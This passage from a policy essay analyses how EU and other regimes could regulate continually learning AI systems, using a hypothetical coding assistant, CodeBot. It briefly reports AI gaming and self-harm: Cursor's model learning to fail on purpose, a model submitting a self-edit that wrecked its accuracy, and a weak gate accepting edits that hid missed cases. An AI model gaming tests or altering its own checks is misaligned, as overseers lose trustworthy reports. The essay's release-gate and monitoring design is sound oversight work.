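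Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This transitional rule is hard to apply to learning systems. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but the definition of a substantial modification refers to an initial conformity assessment, which older systems never had. If a vendor releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 and lets it learn every night, it is unclear when, if ever, the tool would come under the Act. Some vendors may see this as a reason to release early.

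*Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline, and they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In May the Commission published draft guidelines on how to tell whether a system is high-risk, which is a separate question, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. For now, providers have to work out what counts as a substantial modification from the Act and from examples like CERRE's.

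### Changes to a recruitment tool

In CERRE's first example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor had the system assessed for that purpose. The retailer's human resources department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. The retailer would then have a provider's legal duties, because the Act treats whoever makes a substantial modification as the provider of the new system.

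CERRE then varies the example to produce harder cases:

- The retailer uses the same system for every job it advertises, including senior ones.
- It retrains the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the accuracy of the predictions.

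The retraining case is the closest to continual learning. Retraining can affect compliance even if overall accuracy improves, because the Act's requirements cover bias and performance can shift between groups. Many engineers would still call it maintenance, since the new data is of the same kind as the old. A vendor could deal with such shifts in advance by documenting the retraining schedule, the groups it will test and the largest difference between them it will accept. A plan that mentioned only overall accuracy would not settle whether a shift between groups affects compliance.

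A retrained system can also learn from its own earlier outputs. If the tool shortlists fewer women and the retailer then treats past shortlists as examples of good decisions, next year's model will learn from this year's bias. Article 15(4) requires providers of learning systems to guard against such feedback loops, whether or not the learning was planned.

### The incentive to define the first assessment broadly

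CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how much to include in the first assessment. A vendor that has its tool assessed only for entry-level shop jobs may need a new assessment when customers want to use it for managers. Another vendor could include all kinds of jobs, yearly retraining, a range of cut-offs and a future change of model, and might then not need a new assessment for years.

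A broad assessment should take more work, because the provider has to show that the system would meet the requirements throughout the range it describes. If the provider does that work, the public gets a more thorough assessment than a narrow one. The danger is that a provider will describe a wide range but test only a small part of it.

An outside assessor could refuse such a plan. But for the uses in Annex III, the Act currently involves outside assessors only for biometric systems, according to a recital in the EU's amending regulation. The recruitment vendor therefore assesses its own tool and plan. Article 43(4) doesn't limit how many changes a plan may contain, whereas the FDA recommends listing only a few.

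Officials can still examine the plan after release. National market surveillance authorities do most of this work, but the amending regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its data and documents. It can also impose fines, as well as periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to compel a company to cooperate. An official could discover that a provider's plan was too vague to count as pre-determined, but by then the system might have been learning for years.

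### A planned update that disrupts other systems

CERRE's second example is a hospital that has linked four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery. System B uses that estimate when suggesting anaesthetic doses. System C watches for deterioration on the ward and sounds an alarm sooner for patients whom A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges. Each system has passed its own assessment.

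The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a change plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were validated with A's old ratings. Suppose A used to rate 30 of every 100 elderly patients high-risk and now rates only 20 that way. System C, which nobody has changed, therefore gives the other ten looser alarm thresholds. Even if A's new ratings are better estimates of surgical risk, the ward could miss a deterioration it would have caught before the update.

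Every vendor here has kept to its change plan. The gap comes from assessing one system at a time, and CERRE notes that the Act contains little guidance on how companies should tell one another about modifications. A drafter could narrow the gap by requiring the vendor to list in its change plan the known systems that rely on the product's output, and to warn those systems' operators before an update. The hospital would probably have to test the combination, since it may be the only party that knows how the four systems work together.

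### The proposed backstop for small updates

CERRE recommends that routine updates generally not count as substantial modifications, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. It recognises that a permissive rule for individual updates could leave the framework with little effect, so it suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates, none of them substantial alone, has added up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. Because the paper is industry-friendly, its discussion of cumulative drift is decent evidence that the problem is real.

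CERRE doesn't specify how often the check should happen, though the interval affects how far a system can drift before the drift is found. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists women at 96% of the rate for men when it is first assessed, and each monthly retraining lowers this figure by one percentage point. After a year it is 84%, though no single month's drop looks alarming. A quarterly check would find the decline after three points, instead of the twelve that would build up before a yearly check.

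CERRE concedes that quarterly checks would add compliance work. Providers would have to do four times as many as with yearly checks, even if their systems had hardly changed. A less burdensome version would automatically compare every retrained model with the baseline, as the specimen clause for CodeBot does, and require a full reassessment only when a measurement passed a limit. But even a thorough review of System A would not reveal the harm in the hospital, because it appears in Systems B and C.

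### General-purpose systems have no baseline

Article 43(4) does not apply to CodeBot, because coding assistance is not in itself a high-risk use. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of common agents, which lists transparency duties for coding agents, along with cybersecurity law if their code goes into certain products. CodeBot's provider therefore never has to carry out an initial conformity assessment. Without one, there is no assessed purpose or performance against which to judge whether a later version is a substantial modification.

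CERRE identifies the same gap for general-purpose systems as a whole. The Act covers a company that builds a CV-sorting tool on a general chatbot, because the company gives the system a high-risk purpose and so becomes its provider. It is less clear how the Act applies when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some recruiters use it to summarise CVs, and later to compare candidates. Memory would make this even less clear, because an assistant that remembers which candidates a manager preferred might move over several months from summarising to something close to ranking, without anyone deciding that it should. The Act has separate duties for the models underneath such systems, and a code of practice covers updates to the most capable models.

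Nannini and colleagues treat an agent's accumulated memory as part of the "adaptiveness" in the Act's definition of an AI system, so a provider can't avoid the question by keeping the weights fixed. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is their interpretation and not a regulator's ruling, but it follows fairly naturally from Article 43(4), because a provider that can't trace how its system has changed can't show that the changes were the ones it planned.

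### The Machinery Regulation's limits on learning

The European Union has a stricter law for machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements and applies from January 2027. Its definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but some of the regulation's limits apply even to planned changes.

Annex III of the EU regulation requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee from the intended evolution of a machine's "self-evolving behaviour". That assessment must set the limits of the safety functions, which protect people from risk. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, and this prohibition explicitly covers the machine's learning phase.

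The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions. This data is kept for a year, and a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. National authorities can obtain these records on a reasoned request, but only to check that the machine complies with the regulation.

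Under this rule, a warehouse robot that learns from experience may find faster routes within its assigned area, but it may not learn to brake later when someone steps in front of it, even if that would move more parcels and the manufacturer had described the change in a plan. The AI Act's test is whether the provider planned a change, whereas this rule's test is whether the change could be dangerous. The rule isn't quite absolute, because under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

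According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation also requires third-party assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. It is unclear how many products this covers. The certification company Intertek (2025) reads "self-evolving" as including models that stopped learning before sale, arguing that their behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, the category would include most machine-learning safety components and would no longer single out systems that learn in use. Intertek sells assessment services, so it has an interest in a broad reading.

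In its 2026 amendments, the European Union removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43(4) is not on the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect, so learning machines will remain subject to the machinery law's own definition of a substantial modification and its ban on hazardous changes.

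This kind of limit suits a robot because engineers can mark out its movement space in metres and test its brakes. The nearest equivalent for CodeBot would be a fixed list of the files it may open, the commands it may run and the services it may contact. Such a list would prevent some harms however much the model learned, but it would not limit what CodeBot writes, so it could not stop the rise in compliance with requests for malware.

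### Declaring the possible changes before release

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, October 2026) proposes a way to meet Article 43(4) for AI agents that help lenders process credit applications. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is a high-risk use, so the Act's requirements will apply from December 2027. Akhtyamov would freeze the model's weights and let the agent change only its "harness", meaning its written instructions, its logic for calling software tools, and how it combines a set of standard checks. Each change is then a readable edit that someone can test, log and reverse.

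An automatic gate tests each edited version on past cases and accepts the edit only if it meets two conditions. First, the edit must reduce the kind of error that prompted it. Among *n* past cases where that error was possible, let *b* be the number the edit corrects and *c* the number it newly gets wrong. The estimated improvement is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its whole 95% confidence interval must lie above zero. Second, the edited version may get wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

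Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation of compliance screening. The agent flags or clears alerts about people who match an official designation, unfavourable press coverage or a list of political figures, based partly on how much of a company they own. Partway through the 23,000 alerts, the supervisor reinterprets the rule. In one version, the ownership threshold rises from 25% to 40%, so the old harness flags too many people and the system has to repair itself.

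One rejected edit shows why both conditions are needed. The system proposed to stop treating official designations as a reason to flag anyone. On 4,561 past cases that should have been cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. That improvement of 6.2 percentage points easily met the first condition. But 864 of the 6,696 answers that the current version got right, or 12.9%, would have become wrong, mostly because the edited version would have cleared people it should have flagged.

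Over 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov also replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit with fewer visible errors in the latest 500 alerts. It accepted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the final system missed more than 10% of the people it should have flagged. In one group of runs, the system missed 79.7% of these people on average, while its false-alarm rate looked perfect. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases, so flagging fewer people looked like an improvement. Cursor's coding model began to avoid risky edits for a similar reason.

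People have to define what counts as correct for the gate. When Akhtyamov left the old rule's answers on the past cases, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. Someone has to write the new rule as software and use it to relabel the past cases. The gate can also be too strict. When the reinterpretation changed a large share of the answers, the gate blocked the correct repair in half the runs, and raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% solved the problem. A provider relying on Article 43(4) would have to choose this tolerance before release, without knowing which rules would change.

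The simulation is a better test of the gate than of self-improving agents. It used no language model. A simple program applied the harness, and another picked edits at random from a fixed menu that contained the right answer. All the data was synthetic, and no supervisor has reviewed the design. Akhtyamov also acknowledges that finding no harmful edits among the 144 is weak evidence, because the separate test cases came from the same stream and followed the same rule as the gate's own. A credit system would need protection against bias, which the design lacks. The log records changes to the harness, but not changes an outside supplier makes to the underlying model.

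Within those limits, the design shows what a pre-determined change could look like. The menu offered two versions of the ownership check, five types of match that could each be turned on or off, and a threshold that moved in steps of five percentage points. That makes about 1,300 possible harnesses (2 × 32 × 20), few enough for an assessor to test every one before release. A language model that wrote its own instructions would have effectively unlimited options. The provider could still document the gate in advance, but would then have to rely on it almost entirely. Akhtyamov names this case as the next experiment.

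The gate also compares each edit with the current version rather than the originally assessed one, so accuracy could gradually decline, as it could for patient subgroups under Fibresolve's plan. Twenty edits could each pass the gate while spoiling a different 0.5% of the correct answers, about a tenth in total. No gated run accepted more than four edits, so the simulation was unlikely to reveal this problem.

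## Licensing the learning procedure instead of each result

Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. A regulator that spent one working day on each version would need about seven full-time reviewers for this product alone, and Cursor would have replaced each version before its review was finished. The regulator could instead approve the procedure that makes the versions and the organisation that runs it. The provider would then be licensed to release any version that came through that procedure. Food inspectors similarly check a kitchen rather than each meal.

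### What a licence would fix

A medical-device change plan also includes a protocol for making and testing changes, but the FDA approves it for a short list of changes to one device. A procedure licence has no list of expected changes, so it has to say more about the procedure itself. It would need to fix:

- the data the system may learn from, such as accepted and rejected suggestions but not customers' private messages
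- the update rule, meaning which parts of the state may change, what signal drives the change and how large one update may be
- held-out tests, which the procedure never learns from
- the release gate, meaning the results that a new version must reach
- a separation between those who propose updates and those who approve them
- logs of every candidate version, including the failures
- an expiry date, and the grounds on which the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence.

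The regulator would have to read the update rule in detail, because a summary would probably leave out a flaw like the one through which Composer learned to make broken tool calls.

Separating proposal from approval is especially important when software proposes the updates. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the models controlled whether their edits were submitted, and one submitted an edit that ruined its own accuracy. Under a licence, a model could still propose such an edit, but it could not alter the gate that determines whether the edit is released.

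### How carmakers update cars already on the road

UN Regulation 156 is probably the closest thing to a procedure licence in current law. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to Lexploria's copy of the text. It covers software updates for road vehicles and the carmaker's "software update management system", the processes it uses to prepare, check and deliver them. *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software vendor itemis, says that a carmaker must pass two separate assessments, the first of which is of its management system. Without passing the first, it cannot get approval for the vehicle type.

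According to SecureWorld, an approval authority audits the management system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, and it may check at any time whether the company still complies. A certificate can also go out of date when the rules change, since a later series of the regulation may require a different management system. A 2025 amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) therefore requires each certificate to state which series it applies to.

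According to itemis, the carmaker also has to track the software installed on each type of vehicle and show on demand whether an update affects anything the authority approved. A similar duty would be useful for CodeBot, because if one of its suggestions caused damage in March, an investigator would first need to know which nightly version the customer was using.

But the certificate doesn't let a carmaker approve its own steering. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, follows an update that affects compliance with the UN's steering regulation. The company informs the approval authority and obtains an extended approval, and the software gets a new identification number. The company may tell owners that the update is available only after these steps. The authority also tests the product itself, and the regulation's text, as Glama reproduces it, requires the carmaker to submit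 a representative vehicle for those tests.

In effect, the authority certifies that the carmaker can sort its updates. The carmaker must send updates that affect an approved property to the authority, but can release the rest directly to cars. This works because engineers can usually tell whether a change to the entertainment system affects the steering. CodeBot stores its coding skill and its refusals in the same weights, so any nightly update might affect both. An honest provider would have to refer every update to the regulator, who would again have to review a new version every night. A licence for a learning system therefore has to let the provider release updates that may affect safety before any outsider has looked at them, which Regulation 156 does not allow.

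### The FDA's attempt to vouch for firms

In July 2017, the FDA began piloting a more ambitious version of the idea. It wanted to see whether it could appraise a software maker's "culture of quality and organizational excellence" and then give that company's products a shorter review. Nine companies took part. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation.

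Some of the reasons were specific to American administrative law, and Congress could remove them. The FDA took only nine companies because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more the same questions. It could formally try the approach only on new kinds of device using the De Novo route, so it had few devices to study. Any special conditions it set for one of these would also have applied to later devices that claimed equivalence, even if their makers had never been through an appraisal. The agency also couldn't make participants provide more than the law already required.

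Other findings would apply under any statute. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. (Auditors of carmakers have more guidance, since the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* refers to an industry standard, ISO 24089, that closely matches the regulation.) FDA staff also re-examined old applications with a summary of the appraisal in place of some of the usual documents. Either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a full report could work, but a general summary raised more questions than it answered.

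The agency learned more from measurements of how a company's processes performed over time than from the company's written procedures alone. It collected 250 such metrics, in categories that included complaints, defects, releases and rollbacks. A licensing regulator could ask CodeBot's provider for similar figures, such as how many candidate versions failed the gate each month and how many times the company had to withdraw a version after release. If no version ever failed, the regulator should examine the gate more closely.

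The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It wasn't yet ready even to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It did think that a good appraisal could shorten the remaining reviews by covering matters common to all of a company's products.

This is fairly strong evidence against licensing a company on its general competence, because the participants were volunteers and the FDA still wanted to look at their devices. It is weaker evidence against a licence that includes a test of every version, because the pilot assessed whole organisations and never examined whether a regulator could rely on one specified update procedure with its own pass marks.

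### Aviation's line between learned and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted the premise of licensing a learning procedure but has not yet issued such a licence. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The maker of a learned system may retrain it on data from flights and install a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance. For a learning system, the FAA says that "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance has to address the learning itself.

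The roadmap doesn't explain how to do this. It treats learning systems as a research topic and warns that they may pick up inaccurate lessons or gradually lose the safety they had at approval. The FAA thinks these systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace companies, write that the first approvals will go to static models, which are not updated after deployment. One of their examples is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function for its low stakes, since the pilot can ignore the recommendation, but the FAA still required an agreed method for showing that the network met the rules.

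The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is similarly cautious. Its 2024 guidance initially accepts models trained on labelled examples only outside the two most critical classes of aircraft function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency also limits these first applications to models trained offline, which excludes a model that learns in flight. In June, EASA (2026) proposed guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present. This wider scope doesn't by itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can train a model by reinforcement and then freeze it.

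EASA does examine how a model learned. It requires "learning assurance", a set of checks on the training data and the training process. In a paper presented to other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and process that produced it. Supporters of procedure licences could cite this reasoning, but EASA uses these checks in addition to testing the finished model, whereas under a procedure licence the regulator would rely on them after the model had changed.

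### Regulating the developer as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose attaching duties to the company rather than to any particular model or procedure. Their illustrative law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They argue that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and that legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than technical properties such as computing power.

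Continual learning strengthens Ball and Ramakrishnan's case. They ask whether "training compute" should include all the computing used to run a model if models start to learn after release. If it did, almost any popular system would eventually cross a compute threshold. They also note that a duty to report on each "new model" requires a definition of that term. A strict definition would cover trivial changes, while a loose one could miss important ones.

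Their alternative is for the company to report at regular intervals on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and what tests it had used to look for them. It might also have to disclose major decisions between reports. CodeBot's provider would then have to report every quarter, for example, whether or not its updates had added up to a new model, and explain how it had searched for new abilities. That helps with a problem the change plan left open, a dangerous new ability that none of the listed tests measures.

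Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how American law regulates drugs and banks. It regulates drugs mainly product by product, and a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the company does later. A failure in a bank's processes, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and the law mostly regulates banks as institutions. An assistant that its provider updates every night is more like the bank's product than the drug.

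Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, from disclosure rules to something like nuclear regulation, with operating licences and constant inspection. A company might try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that the evasion would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They are more worried that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller companies, and admit they have no very good answer. Learning after release makes this problem worse, because a company that downloads a capable model and retrains it on its users' feedback may never spend close to $1 billion.

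A different objection is that customers may cause the important changes. If CodeBot refuses less because its users object to refusals, the provider's staff, tests and update rule may be unchanged from January to June. An inspector who looked only at the company's conduct would then find nothing wrong.

Many of a bank's losses also start with its customers, and supervisors respond by limiting how much it may lend to any one borrower. A licence could similarly limit how CodeBot's provider uses feedback, since the provider chooses whether feedback changes the weights, whose feedback counts and how much. This is a good answer for weights that the provider updates centrally, but it is less convincing for a memory that a customer fills with its own notes. It fails if a customer runs the updates on its own computers, because the licence would then have to bind the customer, who might be a small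 firm with no safety staff.

### Does a sound procedure produce safe versions?

Diners can infer something about tomorrow's meals from a kitchen inspection partly because the restaurant chooses its ingredients. A system that learns from users is more like a kitchen that cooks whatever its customers bring in, so a review of its learning procedure is a weaker guide to how it will later behave.

Suppose a share *q* of CodeBot's candidate updates are unsafe, and the release gate misses a share *m* of the unsafe ones. If each night is independent, the chance of releasing at least one unsafe version in *N* nights is 1 − (1 − *qm*)ᴺ. A licence that lasted three years, like a carmaker's certificate, would cover about 1,095 nights. If one candidate in 100 is unsafe and the gate misses one in 20 of those, the chance over that term is about 42%.

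Now suppose that CodeBot becomes popular with a different kind of customer, or that a group of users tries to corrupt it, so that one candidate in ten is unsafe. The provider is still following the same procedure, but the chance of at least one unsafe release is now above 99%, and the provider should expect five or six. The regulator could have estimated *m* before granting the licence by testing the gate, but it could not have measured *q*, which depends on what users will do over the next three years.

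The gate's miss rate may also change over time. If the same tests screen every update, the faults that survive will tend to be the ones those tests don't detect. The simple check in Akhtyamov's simulation failed this way because analysts rarely reviewed the cases where the damage appeared. A user who learned what the gate tested could also target faults it doesn't detect.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the gate still tests every version, and that the licence changes only who runs the test and when the regulator gets involved. They can also point out that, for a system that updates every night, the realistic alternative may be a review that comes too late to affect anything.

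The licence can also control the inputs. If no customer may supply more than 0.1% of a night's feedback, an attacker would need at least 100 accounts to control a tenth of it, and a provider has a reasonable chance of noticing 100 new accounts that behave alike. But the cap would not stop the system from drifting toward fewer refusals because thousands of unconnected programmers honestly dislike being refused. Only a gate that compares each version with the baseline would stop that.

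Reviewing a procedure can also reveal faults before they appear in any version. Someone who read Cursor's rule for discarding failed examples might have predicted that the model would learn to fail on purpose. Reading the gate's design would show whether it used the baseline.

These replies justify licensing a procedure whose gate measures the properties that matter, but not relying on a provider's good organisation where no such measurement exists. The FDA pilot suggests the same conclusion. A careful company with separate teams and complete logs is more likely to run its tests honestly, but the tests must still be able to detect the harm.

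### A specimen licence for CodeBot

The following clause is hypothetical, and no bill contains it:

> (1) A provider may release updates made by a learning procedure only if it holds a licence for that procedure. (2) The licence must state the data the procedure may use, the largest share of that data that one customer may contribute, the parts of the system's state that may change, the update rule, the tests and the release gate. The gate must compare every version with the baseline. (3) No person or program that proposes updates may approve them, alter the tests or see the test material. (4) The provider must log every candidate version, including rejected ones, with its data and results. (5) The regulator may submit faulty versions to the gate without warning. (6) A licence lasts one year, and the provider needs the regulator's consent to change anything listed in paragraph (2). (7) The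 regulator may suspend the licence if the provider departs from the procedure, or if the system becomes unsafe even though the provider followed it. During a suspension, the provider may offer a version that the regulator accepts and that does not learn.

Under this licence, CodeBot could learn a new programming language without anyone's permission, because the clause doesn't list the changes CodeBot may make. The provider would need permission to let it start learning from customers' private messages. The regulator would review one procedure a year instead of 365 versions.

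Paragraph (5) deals with a provider that designs a good gate but cheats when running it. Suppose the licence uses the nightly test from the change plan, which lets a version comply with at most 172 of 10,000 harmful requests. A version with a true compliance rate of exactly 2% would pass about one time in forty. If the regulator submitted 60 such versions over the year, one or two should pass. If the provider ran each test five times and kept the best result, about seven would pass, and the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

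To run these checks, the regulator would have to make the faulty versions it plants on the provider's premises, since the provider is unlikely to hand over its weights. The planted versions would also need to look like ordinary candidates, or the provider could run the test properly for those alone. Someone outside the approval team would have to know which versions were planted, so that they could stop any that passed from reaching customers. The regulator would still rely on the provider's logs for all other versions, unless there were technical proof that the provider had followed the procedure.

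The security firm's instance needs its own terms, because the notes it stores are also a form of learning. The licence could treat the rule for writing notes as part of the update rule. For example, a note about coding style could take effect at once, but a note giving the firm's staff standing permission to attack a system would need confirmation from a named person at the firm. The provider would also have to test some instances with their memories in place, as under the change plan.

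Providers would probably resist paragraph (7) most, since they could lose a licence without having broken any rule. It addresses the objection about customers. If users can make the system unsafe while the provider keeps its promises, a regulator that could act only on misconduct would have to let the learning continue. The provider could still sell CodeBot in a frozen form, which would limit its loss. For a coding assistant, that might be tolerable for a few weeks, but customers would start to complain once it fell behind the tools they were using.

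## Limits on how fast and how far a system may change between tests

A procedure licence works only if the regulator understands how a system learns. A legislature could instead limit how fast or how far a system may change before someone tests it again, and leave the learning method to the provider. There are four such limits, but a provider could obey any of them while the system drifted as before.

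### Four limits and the ways round them

A rule could set a minimum number of hours or days between updates. If the minimum were seven days, CodeBot's provider could release new weights only once a week, but it could include the whole week's learning in each release, so CodeBot would change just as much in larger steps. The provider could also run seven copies of CodeBot, update each on a different day, and send customers to whichever was newest. If the rule covered only weights, each customer's stored memory could still change by the minute.

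A rule can limit the size of each update by training steps, examples, computing power or change in measured behaviour. The first three are easy to count but are a poor guide to an update's effect, since the self-edit that ruined a model in Fan's experiment involved no training. Measured behaviour is a better unit, but a provider can still divide one large change into many small ones. CodeBot's nightly drift would pass almost any limit on update size, even if nobody meant to evade it.

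A maximum distance from the baseline limits how much the current system may measurably differ from the version that evaluators assessed. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls such limits "drift bounds" and suggests that crossing one should automatically trigger a new evaluation. A provider can't get around the limit by splitting a large change into small steps, because the steps add up, but it can do so by resetting the baseline. If the limit is a doubling and every reassessment creates a new baseline, CodeBot could go from 1% to 2%, then to 4% and 8%, without breaking the rule. A provider could also choose tests whose results hardly change. It is also disputed whether anyone can measure behavioural distance well enough to certify it.

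A waiting period is the number of days a company must wait before using a new, stronger model for some purpose. The rule needs to define "stronger" and specify which event starts the period. A company could get around the wait by describing each improvement as minor, or by continuing to use a model only slightly weaker than the one it has set aside.

### How much testing an update needs

The main argument for slowing a system down is that tests take time. Suppose evaluators want to know whether CodeBot's compliance with harmful requests has doubled, from 1% to 2%. They accept a one-in-five chance of missing a real doubling (80% power) and a one-in-twenty chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the two-sided 5% level). The number of prompts they need for each of the two versions is roughly

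*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.02. That gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. The table shows what testing every new version would involve over a year. The false alarms are apparent rises in a system that hasn't changed, and the last column assumes that people read every answer at one a minute.

| Time between releases | Versions a year | Test prompts a year | False alarms a year | Full-time readers |
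|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 120,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One night | 365 | 840,000 | 9 | 8 |
| Five hours | 1,752 | 4 million | 44 | 38 |
| One hour | 8,760 | 20 million | 219 | 190 |

Hourly testing would take about 55,000 prompts a day, a tiny fraction of the requests that Cursor's Tab model answers, and software can do most of the work of reading the responses. False alarms are a harder problem, because someone has to decide whether each one is real. Just one test of one property would raise a false alarm about every 40 days with nightly releases, and about every 40 hours with hourly releases.

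Comparing each version with the one before it is almost useless for nightly updates, and it gets harder as updates become more frequent. To detect a single night's rise from 1% to 1.02%, evaluators would need about 3.9 million prompts for each version. If CodeBot drifted at the same speed but updated every hour, they would need more than 2 billion. No regulator could enforce a limit on the measured size of such small updates, but distance from the baseline becomes easier to detect as it grows.

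Other tests can't be run overnight. Human uplift studies, for example, require recruiting people and watching them work to measure how much better they do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Some effects of an update also take time to appear. Jackson and colleagues report that users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but they expect future agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. A provider that released a new version every five hours might then replace each one before most users had judged its work.

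### What companies do now

Jackson and colleagues, describing how they train Cursor's Tab model, noted that most other companies release a new language model only every few months, under a new name. Cursor is the exception, releasing new versions of both Tab and Composer several times a day. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, mentions Tab's updates as a partial step toward continual learning and asks whether the law will be able to permit some kinds of change and not others.

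One reason Cursor releases new versions so quickly is that its training method works best on data produced by the version being trained, which engineers call "on-policy" data. Each training step changes the model slightly, so the old data fits less well. If Cursor had to wait a week between releases, it would be tempted to take many steps using data from an earlier version. Jackson and colleagues say that training on such data increases the chance of over-optimising a behaviour, or pushing it past the point where it helps. A minimum interval between releases could therefore make each one riskier unless the law also limited the number of training steps between them.

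### Reassessment triggers in the EU's code of practice

The EU has no fixed limit of any of these kinds for general-purpose models, but its voluntary code of practice specifies when a company must reassess a model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. A company that signs it gets a recognised way to meet its duties under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to those duties.

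Signatories run light tests, which may be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. A trigger point might depend on time, computing power, the stage of development or how many people have access. A full reassessment is due before a model goes on the market, and again whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. The code's examples include:

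- further training, new tools or more computing power in use that materially change what the model can do or tends to do
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model
- new findings that cast doubt on the original tests.

A signatory must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold, and any of those conditions coming true is a trigger. CodeBot's provider, if the code covered it, could list "harmful compliance above 2%" as one such condition. That would work as a distance limit, and the EU's AI Office would normally see it unredacted, but the company would choose the number, as under SB 53. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment, so a company whose model keeps learning should leave a larger margin than one whose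 model is frozen.

The deadline for reassessment depends on why the model changed. If a deliberate change triggers the reassessment, the company must finish it before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore says the process applies before a significant update. In other cases the company has a "reasonable" time after learning of the problem. CodeBot's drift doesn't fit neatly into either case, because its provider deliberately releases new weights every night but nobody decided that it should refuse less. A drafter could settle this by treating any result of a learning process the provider switched on as a deliberate change.

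Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The first exception would rarely apply to a learning system. But six months is about 180 nights, so if nothing triggered an earlier update, CodeBot would already be complying with 4.6% of harmful requests when the update was due.

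### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed five principles for legislation, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better AI models).

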